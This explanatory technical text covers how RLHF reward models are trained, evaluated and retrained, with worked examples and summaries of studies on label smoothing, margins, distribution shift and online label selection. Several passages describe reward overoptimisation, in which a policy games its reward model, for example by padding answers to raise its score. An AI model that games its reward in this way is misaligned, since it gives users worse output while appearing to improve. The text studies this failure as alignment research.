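1. Set each label to 1 for the response the labeller chose, as usual.
2. Make a pass through the data, updating the reward model on the current labels.
3. Use the updated model to predict every choice in the dataset, and move each label part of the way towards the prediction.
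4. Repeat with the softened labels.

If s is the share of the distance that a label moves and q is the new prediction, the update is

new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · q

In the paper's experiments with language models, s was 0.7. If the prediction for the warm reply is 0.711 after a pass, its label falls from 1 to 0.798. The distance between the prediction and the label shrinks from 0.289 to 0.087, so the next pass widens the gap much less.

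The method relies on the scores and the labels changing at different speeds. When labellers have compared two responses many times, the scores change quickly, and the predictions approach the observed preference before the labels have changed much. When a pair has few comparisons, the labels move towards one-half first, and the gap between the scores stays near zero. This helps keep the model from strongly preferring one response on the basis of a few comparisons, without a separate estimate of its uncertainty.

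The speeds have to be right, though. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the process runs until nothing changes, all the scores become equal and every label becomes one-half, so the reward model is useful only partway through. At the end of each pass, they went back to the saved version with the lowest loss on separate validation data. They also tried a variant that keeps the original labels and gives less weight to uncertain pairs. This variant can end at the true scores, but it did worse in preliminary tests and still overfitted.

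A wrong prediction can also overwrite a correct label. If the model still predicted 35.4% on each pass, the label for the short fix would fall to 0.548 after one pass and 0.412 after two, and training would then favour the long explanation. This is useful if the labeller made a mistake, but if the original label was correct, it trains the model to prefer the worse answer.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices among 10 or 20 options, with 60 comparisons in total. Ordinary training overfitted, while the loss under smoothing fell until it levelled off. They used only one random seed, so the test illustrates the argument more than it measures the size of the benefit.

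They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the ground truth. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the test loss kept falling with smoothing. They also trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. Its true score fell after a few thousand steps when it was trained against the ordinary reward model, but kept rising when it was trained against the smoothed one. Each policy was trained with the saved reward model that had the lowest evaluation loss, so the ordinary method also had early stopping.

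These results are encouraging, but they come from small models under favourable conditions. The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the errors came from random variation in the labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias may also contribute to overoptimisation. If most labellers preferred long answers, for example, softening the labels would not remove that bias.

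### Ties and strengths of preference

Labellers often rate two responses on a scale instead of only picking the better one. Lambert compares a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude, which forced labellers to favour one response. Most developers then reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". InstructGPT's developers allowed ties but dropped them before training. Developers can instead keep a tie by giving it a label of 0.5 in the loss, so that each gradient step on that pair pulls the two scores together.

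Strength can enter through the label as well. If "much better" becomes a label of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, and training has no reason to go further. Another approach is to require a larger gap, or margin, for a stronger preference. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the best-known version, which subtracts a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −ln σ(Δ − m)

Subtracting a margin of 1 turns the presentation pair's gap of 0.9 into −0.1, which raises its loss from 0.341 to 0.744 even though the model ranks the two responses correctly. In Meta's tests, the margin improved accuracy on pairs where one response was clearly better, and a larger margin improved it more. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes.

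The margin distorts the scores in a predictable way. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a pair and the program applies a margin of 1 whichever response wins. The loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.43, which the ordinary formula converts to a preference probability of 81% instead of 70%. The scores still put the responses in the right order, but the gap no longer gives the true preference probability.

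Mixing datasets also makes margins harder to set, because a difference of 2 means something different on a five-point scale than on a ten-point one. *UltraFeedback* describes setting the margin to the difference between two ratings, rescaled to at most 1 to keep training stable, and to zero for datasets that contain only rankings. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's own confidence, so it doesn't need human ratings, and reports better accuracy and better results on later tasks.

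Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew. That fits the margin's purpose of recording how strong a preference is, since a large set of plain choices already carries some of that information because people agree more often when one response is much better. Lambert reports that none of the many modifications to the loss has become standard. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared the Bradley–Terry loss with several alternatives and found that some gained slightly on difficult conversations, safety or reasoning but lost on ordinary chat, and that the plain loss gave the best balance. The Skywork developers put more weight on the data, and trained their final models on a refined subset of about 66,000 of the 378,000 pairs they had collected.

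### Centring and length

The scores have no fixed zero, so they can all drift up or down together during training. InstructGPT's developers corrected this after training by adding a constant, chosen so that responses written by labellers had an average score of 0. Another way is to add a small penalty to the loss during training, proportional to the square of the sum of each pair's scores. For the presentation pair, whose scores add up to 1.7, a penalty of 0.01 times the square adds 0.029 to the loss. Scores near zero are easier to monitor and give reinforcement learning a sensible starting scale.

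Length needs more care because it can affect the order of the responses. A simple correction is to score a large sample of responses, fit a line relating score to length, and subtract the part of each score that length predicts. Suppose scores rise by 0.25 for every 100 extra words, and the long explanation of the crash has 300 more words than the short fix. Subtracting 0.75 from the explanation's score changes the gap from −0.6 to 0.15, which corrects the model's mistake. But if longer responses tend to win because they contain more useful detail, the subtraction penalises that detail. Collecting more comparisons in which the shorter response is better could help the model learn to distinguish useful detail from length.

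Developers can at least check for the problem by measuring accuracy separately on pairs where labellers chose the shorter response. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a broader test called RM-Bench, which checks whether reward models detect small changes in content and whether differences in style cause errors.

### Reward models that write a judgement

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and produces its verdict as text. In the simplest version, a developer gives an existing language model a prompt and two responses, asks for a short comparison, and then asks it to name the better response or declare a tie. Lambert reproduces an early set of these instructions, which include disregarding the order and length of the responses. The instructions may not work, so developers can check for an effect of order by swapping the two responses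 and seeing whether the verdict changes.

The output can still be a probability. If the judge picks the warm reply in seven runs out of ten, the estimate is 70%. The program can also read the probability that the language model gives to each possible verdict, and developers can train those probabilities with the same cross-entropy loss. A scalar reward model has to produce its score as soon as it has processed the response, while a generative one can first write out a calculation or check the response against the instructions. This extra writing makes each score slower to produce, which matters because reinforcement learning may need millions of scores.

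*GRAM* (2025) presents a general-purpose generative reward model. Developers can use it directly to rank responses or train a policy, or they can first fine-tune it on labelled comparisons from their own task.

More recent work has focused on the guidance judges receive. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares judges that follow rubrics, which are lists of criteria, with judges that receive an evaluation "skill". The method develops its skills on 500 benchmark cases and tests them on others. In each case, the judge picks the best of four responses in shuffled order, and the results are averaged over three runs. Improving a judge this way changes its instructions but not its parameters, so developers can read the changes.

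According to Lambert, generative reward models still tend to score lower than conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks. The gap depends heavily on which language model does the judging, so it could change as those models improve.

### Checking the fit

The basic check is to hold back some comparisons and count how often the labeller chose the response that the model scored higher. The held-back data should come from different prompts, or the model may already have trained on the same responses in other pairs. InstructGPT's developers also separated the data by customer, and they tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of labellers who had supplied none of its training data. Accuracy was 69.6% for these labellers and 72.4% for those in the training group. Neither figure is as poor as it looks, because labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate.

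Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so developers also measure the average loss, often called log loss, on the held-back comparisons. This loss can rise while accuracy stays the same if the model becomes more confident in its mistakes. A calibration check shows whether the model's confidence is justified. Developers collect the pairs for which the model predicts about 90% and count how often its favoured response won. If it won 75% of the time, the gaps are about 2.2 when they should be about 1.1. Halving all the scores would correct this group without changing the accuracy. It would also restore the intended weight of the KL penalty.

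Public benchmarks measure reward models' accuracy on a common set of cases. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used one, which covers chat, reasoning and safety and pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked first on it in late 2024. By 2025, the benchmark had become too easy to separate the best models well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with new human prompts, on which models scored about 20 points lower on average.

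RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases on factual accuracy, staying on topic, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. In every category except ties, a model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25% right, compared with 50% on the original benchmark. This format may account for much of the drop in scores. A model that ordered 90% of pairs correctly would get only 73% of the four-way cases right if its errors were independent. The two benchmarks' percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

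### From accuracy to a better policy

Developers want a reward model that produces a good policy, and benchmark accuracy measures this only indirectly. Lambert, who helped create both versions of RewardBench, calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Its own benchmark has 18,593 prompts and about 114,000 responses, and its developers checked the results against policies trained by RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with performance in later use, so choosing better test cases seems to help.

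Even a good test of a reward model can miss differences that affect the policy trained on it. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their smoothing experiment on Reddit summaries, the two training methods produced reward models with only slightly different loss and accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed substantially in true score.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses how fast reinforcement learning changes the probability of each response. In its equations, the change depends on the response's score minus the average score of the policy's responses, and on the square of the response's current probability. If a reward model gives all of a policy's usual responses nearly the same score, the policy will improve slowly even if the model ranks them perfectly. Errors in scoring responses that the policy almost never gives have little effect at first.

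Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, and their true scores are 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which puts every pair in the right order. Another scores them 0.5, 0 and 2.5, which puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. If training can adjust each response's probability separately and applies no KL penalty, the policy's true average score initially rises ten times as fast with the less accurate model, because its scores separate the best response clearly from the rest. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by ten would close the gap in this example. A single multiplier would not be enough for a reward model whose scores are well spread on some prompts and bunched together on others, because it would scale the scores on every prompt equally.

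## Why is the second model retrained as the language model changes?

The reward model learns from labellers' comparisons of responses from an earlier version of the policy. As the policy trains against the reward model, it writes more and more responses unlike any in those comparisons, and the reward model can only extrapolate to them. Researchers call this distribution shift. A reward model that predicts preferences well at the start of a round can therefore be badly wrong by the end, even if people's preferences have not changed. The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the newer responses and retrain the reward model.

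### An example with the length of answers

Suppose labellers compare 100-word answers with 300-word answers to the same questions, and 70% prefer the longer one. Suppose also that a simplified reward model scores each answer by multiplying its length, in hundreds of words, by a single parameter, φ. The longer answer then scores 2φ higher. The loss is lowest when this gap is 0.847, the value that converts to 70%, so φ is 0.424.

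The policy can now raise its score by writing more, and after some training its answers reach 600 words. The reward model predicts that 78% of people would prefer a 600-word answer to a 300-word one, but only 20% would, because the extra words are padding. The data contains no evidence against the prediction, since no labeller has seen an answer longer than 300 words.

In the second round, labellers compare 300-word answers with 600-word ones, and 20% choose the longer answer. The developers can retrain the reward model on the new comparisons alone or on equal numbers of old and new ones.

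| Comparisons used | Best φ | Predicted preference for 300 words over 100 | Predicted preference for 600 words over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.424 | 70% | 78% |
| Second round | −0.462 | 28% | 20% |
| Both, equally | −0.156 | 42% | 38% |
| True preference | | 70% | 20% |

The labellers' tastes stayed the same, but the target parameter φ* changes sign between the first two rows because they compared different responses. Pooling the comparisons does not solve the problem here, because a single slope cannot represent a rise followed by a fall. The pooled fit reverses the first preference.

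A reward model that could score each length separately would fit both rounds exactly, with scores of 0 for 100 words, 0.85 for 300 and −0.54 for 600. The same scores would minimise the loss on any mixture of the comparisons, but developers would still need the second round's comparisons to find the score for 600 words. A large neural network is closer to this case, at least for length, because it can represent a preference that rises and then falls, so its main problem is missing comparisons.

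### Whether the target settles down

If the developers in the example keep only the latest comparisons, the preference model rewards short answers after its second fit. The language model then shortens its answers, perhaps to under 100 words, and people want more detail. They prefer longer answers in the third round of comparisons, and the preference model could keep alternating between rewarding short answers and long ones.

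Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, connect this problem to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later meet. Let D(φ) be the distribution of prompts and responses that results from training a policy against the reward model with parameters φ. A reward model is performatively stable if its parameters φ_s satisfy

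φ_s = argmin_φ E_{D(φ_s)}[ loss(φ) ]

Developers could train a policy against this reward model, collect comparisons of the policy's responses, refit the reward model to those comparisons, and get the same parameters back.

A theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, with the distance to that model shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with one lowest point), and a small change in the reward model must cause only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that the last condition generally fails, because a slightly different reward model can lead reinforcement learning to a very different policy. A neural network's loss is also not usually strongly convex in its parameters.

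The weaker the KL penalty, the more abrupt the change can be. At the optimum of the training objective, a score gap between two responses multiplies their relative odds by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If retraining moves a gap from −0.01 to 0.01 and β is 0.1, the odds change by a factor of 1.22. If β is 0.0001, the value in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the factor is e^200, and the policy would switch almost entirely from one response to the other. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but with a weak penalty, small errors can still change the policy substantially.

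Even if this loop became stable, the policy might not be good. A reward model can accurately predict preferences among the responses the policy generates and still undervalue a better response that the policy never produces. The policy also influences which comparisons the reward model learns from next. Gauthier and colleagues therefore analyse the loop as a game between the two models, and describe a failure that can occur in it, which they call alignment collapse.

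### How developers have run the loop

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale version at Anthropic. Crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks, talked with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. The project collected these comparisons in three phases, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models.

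| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model without preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, usually 16, according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The last phase ran for about five weeks, and the researchers updated the models roughly once a week. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models on the combined data and trained new policies against those reward models. They called this "online" training but noted that the word usually means continuing to train the same model rather than training a new one each round, as they did.

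Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models because the models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. A policy trained to earn high scores can supply that data, because its responses tend to fall in that range. But reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, and comparing two nearly identical responses adds little to the reward model's training. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by showing crowdworkers responses from several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

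The final reward model, trained on all three sets, predicted 74% of the held-back choices in the first set, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart, so the lower accuracy alone is not evidence that the retraining failed.

Human comparisons test the scores more directly, by showing whether people prefer the resulting policies as often as the scores predict. On the paper's scale, a rise of 1 in the average score should correspond to about 174 Elo points, or winning 73% of comparisons with the earlier model. The policies in the last phase improved considerably during training, but crowdworkers' choices did not match the reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift, so weekly updates had not eliminated that shift.

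Crowdworkers clearly preferred policies trained with data from the last phase to policies trained without it. However, the newer policies also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. To control for these differences, the researchers trained two more policies on helpfulness alone, with identical settings. The reward model for one was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the first phase, and the reward model for the other was trained on about 15,000 from each of the three phases. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on data from all three phases.

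This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original model's responses. It is weaker evidence for weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 phase, which needed only one earlier reward model. The reinforcement learning prompts also differed, because they came from the two sets of comparisons. Bai and colleagues add that the crowdworkers probably got better at the task as the project went on. The experiment did not compare weekly updates with more or less frequent ones, but researchers at DeepMind have examined that question separately.

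Meta also worked on Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) in rounds, collecting new comparisons of responses from its recent models. For Llama 3, Meta used the reward model to select responses for supervised fine-tuning, and used DPO to train the policy directly on the comparisons. Retraining the reward model therefore affected the policy mainly through the fine-tuning responses it was used to select.

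A more recent design does not depend on new human labels during reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that also acts as its own critic. Its developers first taught it to judge responses during supervised fine-tuning, using public and in-house preference data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against written rubrics. Some of these rubrics are meant to stop the model from exploiting the critic.

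The training program keeps updating the critic while the policy trains, so that the critic can keep up with changes in the policy's responses. The updates use the policy's answers to prompts with checkable solutions, such as mathematics problems. They are also meant to make the critic a better judge of creative writing and other open-ended work.

This approach requires few resources and keeps part of the critic's data current. But correct answers to mathematics problems don't show which responses users prefer. If the policy's essays become longer and more padded, checkable problems don't directly show that readers dislike the change, so the critic has to rely on its rubrics and earlier training to detect it. The report's account of the method does not compare the updated critic with a fixed one, so it does not establish how much the updates help.

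### What to carry over between rounds

At the start of each round, developers have to decide what to do with the old comparisons, reward model and policy.

Theoretical work commonly assumes that comparisons are pooled across rounds. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines each round's dataset as the previous one plus the new labels. The method in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one new comparison in each round and refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. As long as people's preferences stay the same, an old comparison remains valid evidence about the two responses in it, even if the current policy would no longer generate either.

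That reasoning fails when what the second model predicts depends on the policy. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) covers multi-turn conversations, where a clarifying question is only valuable if the model uses the reply well. Its second model estimates how well the rest of the conversation will go if the current policy continues it. Training on conversations with an older policy would produce estimates for that policy instead, so each round uses only the logs from the latest deployment.

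Each round, the reward model can start from the same base model or from its own parameters at the end of the last round. Ziegler and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both restarted from the base model. Continuing saves computation, but if developers also pool the data, the reward model trains on the first round's comparisons again in every round. By the end of the fourth round, it would have seen them four times and the newest comparisons once. This repetition makes overfitting more likely, which is why most developers train for only one pass.

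*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) does not fine-tune the previous round's models further, in order to avoid overfitting. It updates the reward model with pairs that contrast the policy's responses before and after an update, along with earlier pairs labelled by the original reward model. Using only the before-and-after pairs made the reward model slightly worse and harmed the policy even less. Both models improved again in a second round.

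Developers can restart the policy from the supervised model and repeat reinforcement learning against the new reward model, but this discards the previous round's improvements along with its mistakes. Continuing from the latest policy keeps both, and developers then have to choose which reference model the KL penalty uses. If they reset the reference to the latest policy in each round, the penalty covers only the new drift, and the total distance from the supervised model can keep growing. Kimi K2's training objective, for example, measures change from the previous policy.

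### A test over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues compared these choices in a simulation. They took prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of 52,000 instructions for testing preference methods. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, replaced human labellers. The reward models being tested had 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs), and the policy had 410 million. Because the gold model never changed, the researchers could measure a policy's "true" score at any point, which is impractical with people.

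In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a reward model from the same starting point for five passes over the data, then trained the policy with 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. Most configurations ran for four rounds with eight random seeds. Each seed took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, plus about 18 hours to compute the gold scores.

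| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool every round | Highest gold scores |
| | Sample equally from every round, keeping the total fixed | Slightly better than latest only |
| | Latest round only | Much better than a single round, but below pooling |
| Reward model | Latest only | About as good as combining models |
| | Average the scores or the parameters of all rounds' models | No clear gain over the latest model |
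| | Use the lowest score from any round's model | Improved greatly with larger reward models |
| Policy's starting point | Supervised version | Most reliable |
| | Partway towards the previous policy | Improved steadily but did not catch up |
| | Previous policy | Failed to recover from early overoptimisation |

The paper plots gold scores against the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model. In the first round, scores collapsed and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that started from the supervised model kept positive scores at high divergence, whichever comparisons their reward models were trained on. Pooling comparisons helped most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and the three data options already ranked in the same order in the second round.

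A divergence of 200 is large. Over a response of 256 tokens, the maximum length in the experiment, it means that the policy typically gives each token it writes about 2.2 times the probability that the supervised model would. But at the paper's β of 0.0001, the penalty for this divergence is only 0.02. The penalty therefore did little to constrain the policy, and the improvement came from better reward models.

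Pooling helped partly because it provided more data. In the fourth round, the pooled reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons and the others on 1,000. Sampling 1,000 comparisons from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest 1,000, so variety alone contributed little. But the improvement over the first round didn't come only from having more data, because reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, which had the same number. The newer responses were more informative, as in Bai and colleagues' controlled test.

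Pooling also works well with restarting the policy, because the pooled comparisons cover the kinds of responses a restarted policy produces as it trains. It begins by writing like the supervised model, then moves through the kinds of responses that earlier policies wrote. In the length example, a reward model fitted only to the second round would wrongly prefer 100 words to 300, and a restarted policy begins in that range.

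Pooling requires more training. Over four rounds, one pass per round through the pooled data adds up to 10,000 comparisons, against 4,000 for the other options, though all three need the same number of new labels. Averaging the scores of several reward models avoids the larger dataset, but each model must then score every response during reinforcement learning. Averaging their parameters into a single model avoids both the larger dataset and the extra scoring. With 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the methods that used several models' scores came close to pooling by the fourth round, so the ranking may depend on scale.

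### The cost of each way to restart the policy

Returning to the supervised version was the safest choice, but it discards the earlier reinforcement learning, so every round has to repeat that learning within its 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the policy can improve.

Continuing from the previous policy was the riskiest option. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised version, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues blame the long run of training, which had made the policy's responses less varied. When responses are nearly all alike, few are better than the rest, so even an accurate reward model has little to reinforce.

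The middle option averages parameters. If π_start is the policy at the start of the previous round and π_end the policy at its end, the next round begins at

(1 − η) · π_start + η · π_end

where the sum applies to the parameters of the two policies. With η at 1, this is the same as continuing from the previous policy, and a smaller η keeps less of the last round's change. On average, these policies improved from round to round, but averaging could not rescue the seeds that had overoptimised most strongly. It worked considerably better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or overtake full restarts after more rounds, which they did not test, and that early stopping matters more when the policy does not return to its supervised version.

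Even the best combination gave diminishing returns. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the trained and gold reward models, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had drifted far enough, and they diverged fastest in the first round. A retrained reward model covers the last policy's responses, but the next policy can still write responses unlike them.

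These results come from small models and a single artificial labeller whose preferences never change. The gold model also gives each response a single score, so circular preferences cannot arise. Human labellers disagree with one another, and a project may hire different people between rounds. Old comparisons could then reflect different tastes from new ones, which would weaken the case for pooling them.

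### Reusing old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so some researchers have tried to adapt the reward model with comparisons they already have. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) proposed filtered reward fine-tuning, which selects the old comparisons most relevant to the current policy. They paused training and had the policy answer the prompts in an existing preference dataset. Another model converted each new answer, and the two labelled responses to the same prompt, into lists of numbers that represent style. The researchers used these lists to measure how similar the new answer was to each labelled response, and kept up to 2,000 of about 75,000 comparisons. They then fine-tuned the reward model on this subset and resumed training the policy.

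The method can select comparisons where the policy's answer resembles the preferred response, the rejected response or both. These comparisons help the reward model discourage the policy's current behaviour when the answer resembles the rejected response, and reinforce it when the answer resembles the preferred one.

Krishna and Sahoo tested four selection rules on GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which answers were more helpful. These are the percentages of comparisons that the filtered method won against ordinary PPO:

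| Selection rule | Against PPO with 2,000 records, rounds 1 and 2 | Against PPO with 75,000 records, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to both responses | 54, 55 | 38, 41 |
| Half similar to preferred, half to rejected | 50, 53 | 36, 55 |
| Similar to rejected response | 53, 57 | 37, 55 |
| Similar to preferred response | 56, 59 | 40, 41 |

With equal numbers of records in the first round, the four selection rules had an advantage of 0 to 6 percentage points over an even split. All four did better in the second round, when 29% to 49% of the selected prompts were new, so the selection changed with the policy to some extent. Two of the rules, using about 4,000 records, then beat the baseline that used 75,000. Each round took about 1.5 hours of PPO training, compared with 56 hours for that baseline.

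The results do not clearly favour one rule, since the rule that did best against the small baseline still lost to the large baseline. Krishna and Sahoo also note that they ran only two rounds, used a small model and collected no human judgements of the results. More fundamentally, filtering can only choose from responses that people have already compared. If none of the 75,000 comparisons contained a 600-word answer, the filter would return the nearest shorter ones, and the reward model could go on predicting that people prefer longer answers.

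## How often should it be updated, and which responses should be compared?

Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models about once a week, and Wolf and colleagues did so after every 1,000 comparisons. Developers can also update both models after every small batch of labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, and used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare. With both changes, fewer than 20,000 labels were enough to match conventional training on 200,000, though the labels came from a simulator rather than from people.

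### Four training schedules

The policy in these experiments was a Gemma model with about 9 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. There were 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison of two responses for each prompt. The researchers collected labels in batches of 64, so a full run had 3,125 batches. They compared four methods:

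| Method | Policy that writes the responses | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the last retraining | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), restarting both models and using all the labels so far |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch, continuing from the current parameters |
| Information-directed | The current policy | As in the online method, but with pairs chosen by uncertainty |

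According to Asghari and colleagues, the periodic method works better with a shorter period, but each update retrains both models from scratch on a growing dataset. A full run requires about eight retrainings with a 400-batch period, and would require 3,125 if the models were retrained after every batch. The online method avoids restarting by making a small change to the existing models each time.

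### One online update

For each prompt in a batch, the current policy writes sixteen responses, and the training program picks two at random for comparison. It takes a gradient step on the reward model using the 64 new labels, then updates the policy.

The signal for the policy update is the reward model's predicted probability that a response beats its rival, minus one-half. If the model gives the warm reply to the panicking presenter an 80% chance of beating the blunt one, the signal is +0.3 for the warm reply and −0.3 for the blunt one. The program multiplies each signal by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which makes the warm reply more likely and the blunt one less likely. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent parameters, so the policy can still drift further from the original.

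The policy also learns from pairs that nobody has labelled. For each labelled prompt, the program uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses as a second pair. It then samples sixteen responses from the policy for each of 64 further prompts, and forms two pairs per prompt from the two highest- and two lowest-scoring responses. A batch of 64 labels can therefore yield 256 pairs for updating the policy.

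This may help explain why Asghari and colleagues had less success when they updated the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best direct version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online method. They do not name the direct losses they tried, and they developed all their methods by trial and error, so a better direct method might have narrowed the gap.

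### A small nudge to prevent collapse

Earlier online methods tend to improve for a while and then suddenly get much worse. Developers can go back to a version saved before the collapse, or delay it by lowering the learning rate, but in these experiments both remedies gave worse results than a third one. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, ε, to every signal:

signal for y₁ = P_φ(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) − 1/2 + ε

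If ε were 0.02, the signals in the example would become +0.32 and −0.28, so the upward push would be slightly stronger than the downward one. With this "affirmative nudge", the policy kept improving without a lower learning rate.

The paper reports that the nudge works but does not explain why. In the textbook algorithm, adding the same constant to every signal would make no difference on average, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. But here the policy picks each token from only its five most likely candidates, so the constant tends to raise their combined probability. This may prevent a gradual shift towards unlikely tokens as training makes the losing responses less probable.

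### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Picking pairs at random can waste labels. In one example from the paper, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The reward model would learn almost nothing from a choice between the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would be informative.

To find informative pairs automatically, the information-directed method adds 100 small heads to the reward model, all using the same hidden states. Each head adds two networks' outputs to the main score. One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on the labels. The random networks make the heads' predictions differ at the start. Where the labels provide enough evidence, the trained networks learn to cancel out the random ones and the predictions converge, but elsewhere they continue to differ.

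Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the program calculates the preference probability under all 100 heads, then requests a label for the pair with the largest variance. If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero, even though people are predicted to be evenly split. If half the heads predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is more accurate.

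### How large the gains were

The researchers measured each policy by its win rate against the original policy on 1,000 separate prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. In fewer than 313 batches, before the periodic method's first retraining was due, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues write that earlier research on active exploration reported two- to fivefold gains on a much narrower range of prompts.

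The comparison between the online and information-directed methods is good evidence for choosing pairs by uncertainty, because little else differed. The information-directed method also had extra layers in its main reward head, but these did not help the other methods. The evidence on update frequency is less clear, because some of the online method's advantage over the offline and periodic methods could come from other changes. It also used the nudge and trained the policy on the best and worst of sixteen responses, while the other two used random pairs.

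The simulator was a reward model trained on real human choices and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the policy. It scored both responses, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used that probability to choose between them at random. The reward models being tested used the same formula, so their central assumption was true by design. As in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, preferences could not be circular or change. The simulator also judged the final policies, so a policy that exploited one of its flaws would have appeared to improve. Asghari and colleagues did not aim to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

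Their most striking figure is a projection. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the offline and information-directed results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each method. Extending both curves suggests that information-directed training on 1 million labels would match offline training on 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. No run went beyond 200,000 labels, so the offline curve has to extend 5,000 times further than the data.

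Small errors in the fit would greatly change the gain projected at 1 million labels. For the gain to grow from about 10 at 20,000 labels, which was measured in a simulation, to 1,000 at 1 million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230. The 1,000-fold projection also depends on both curves keeping their shape up to 1 million labels.

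### Close contests or clear differences

Other researchers disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' advice on estimating score gaps.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead favour response pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, because recent research suggests these give a good signal for fine-tuning. Their selection methods produced comparable or better policies with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data that fixed selection rules needed.

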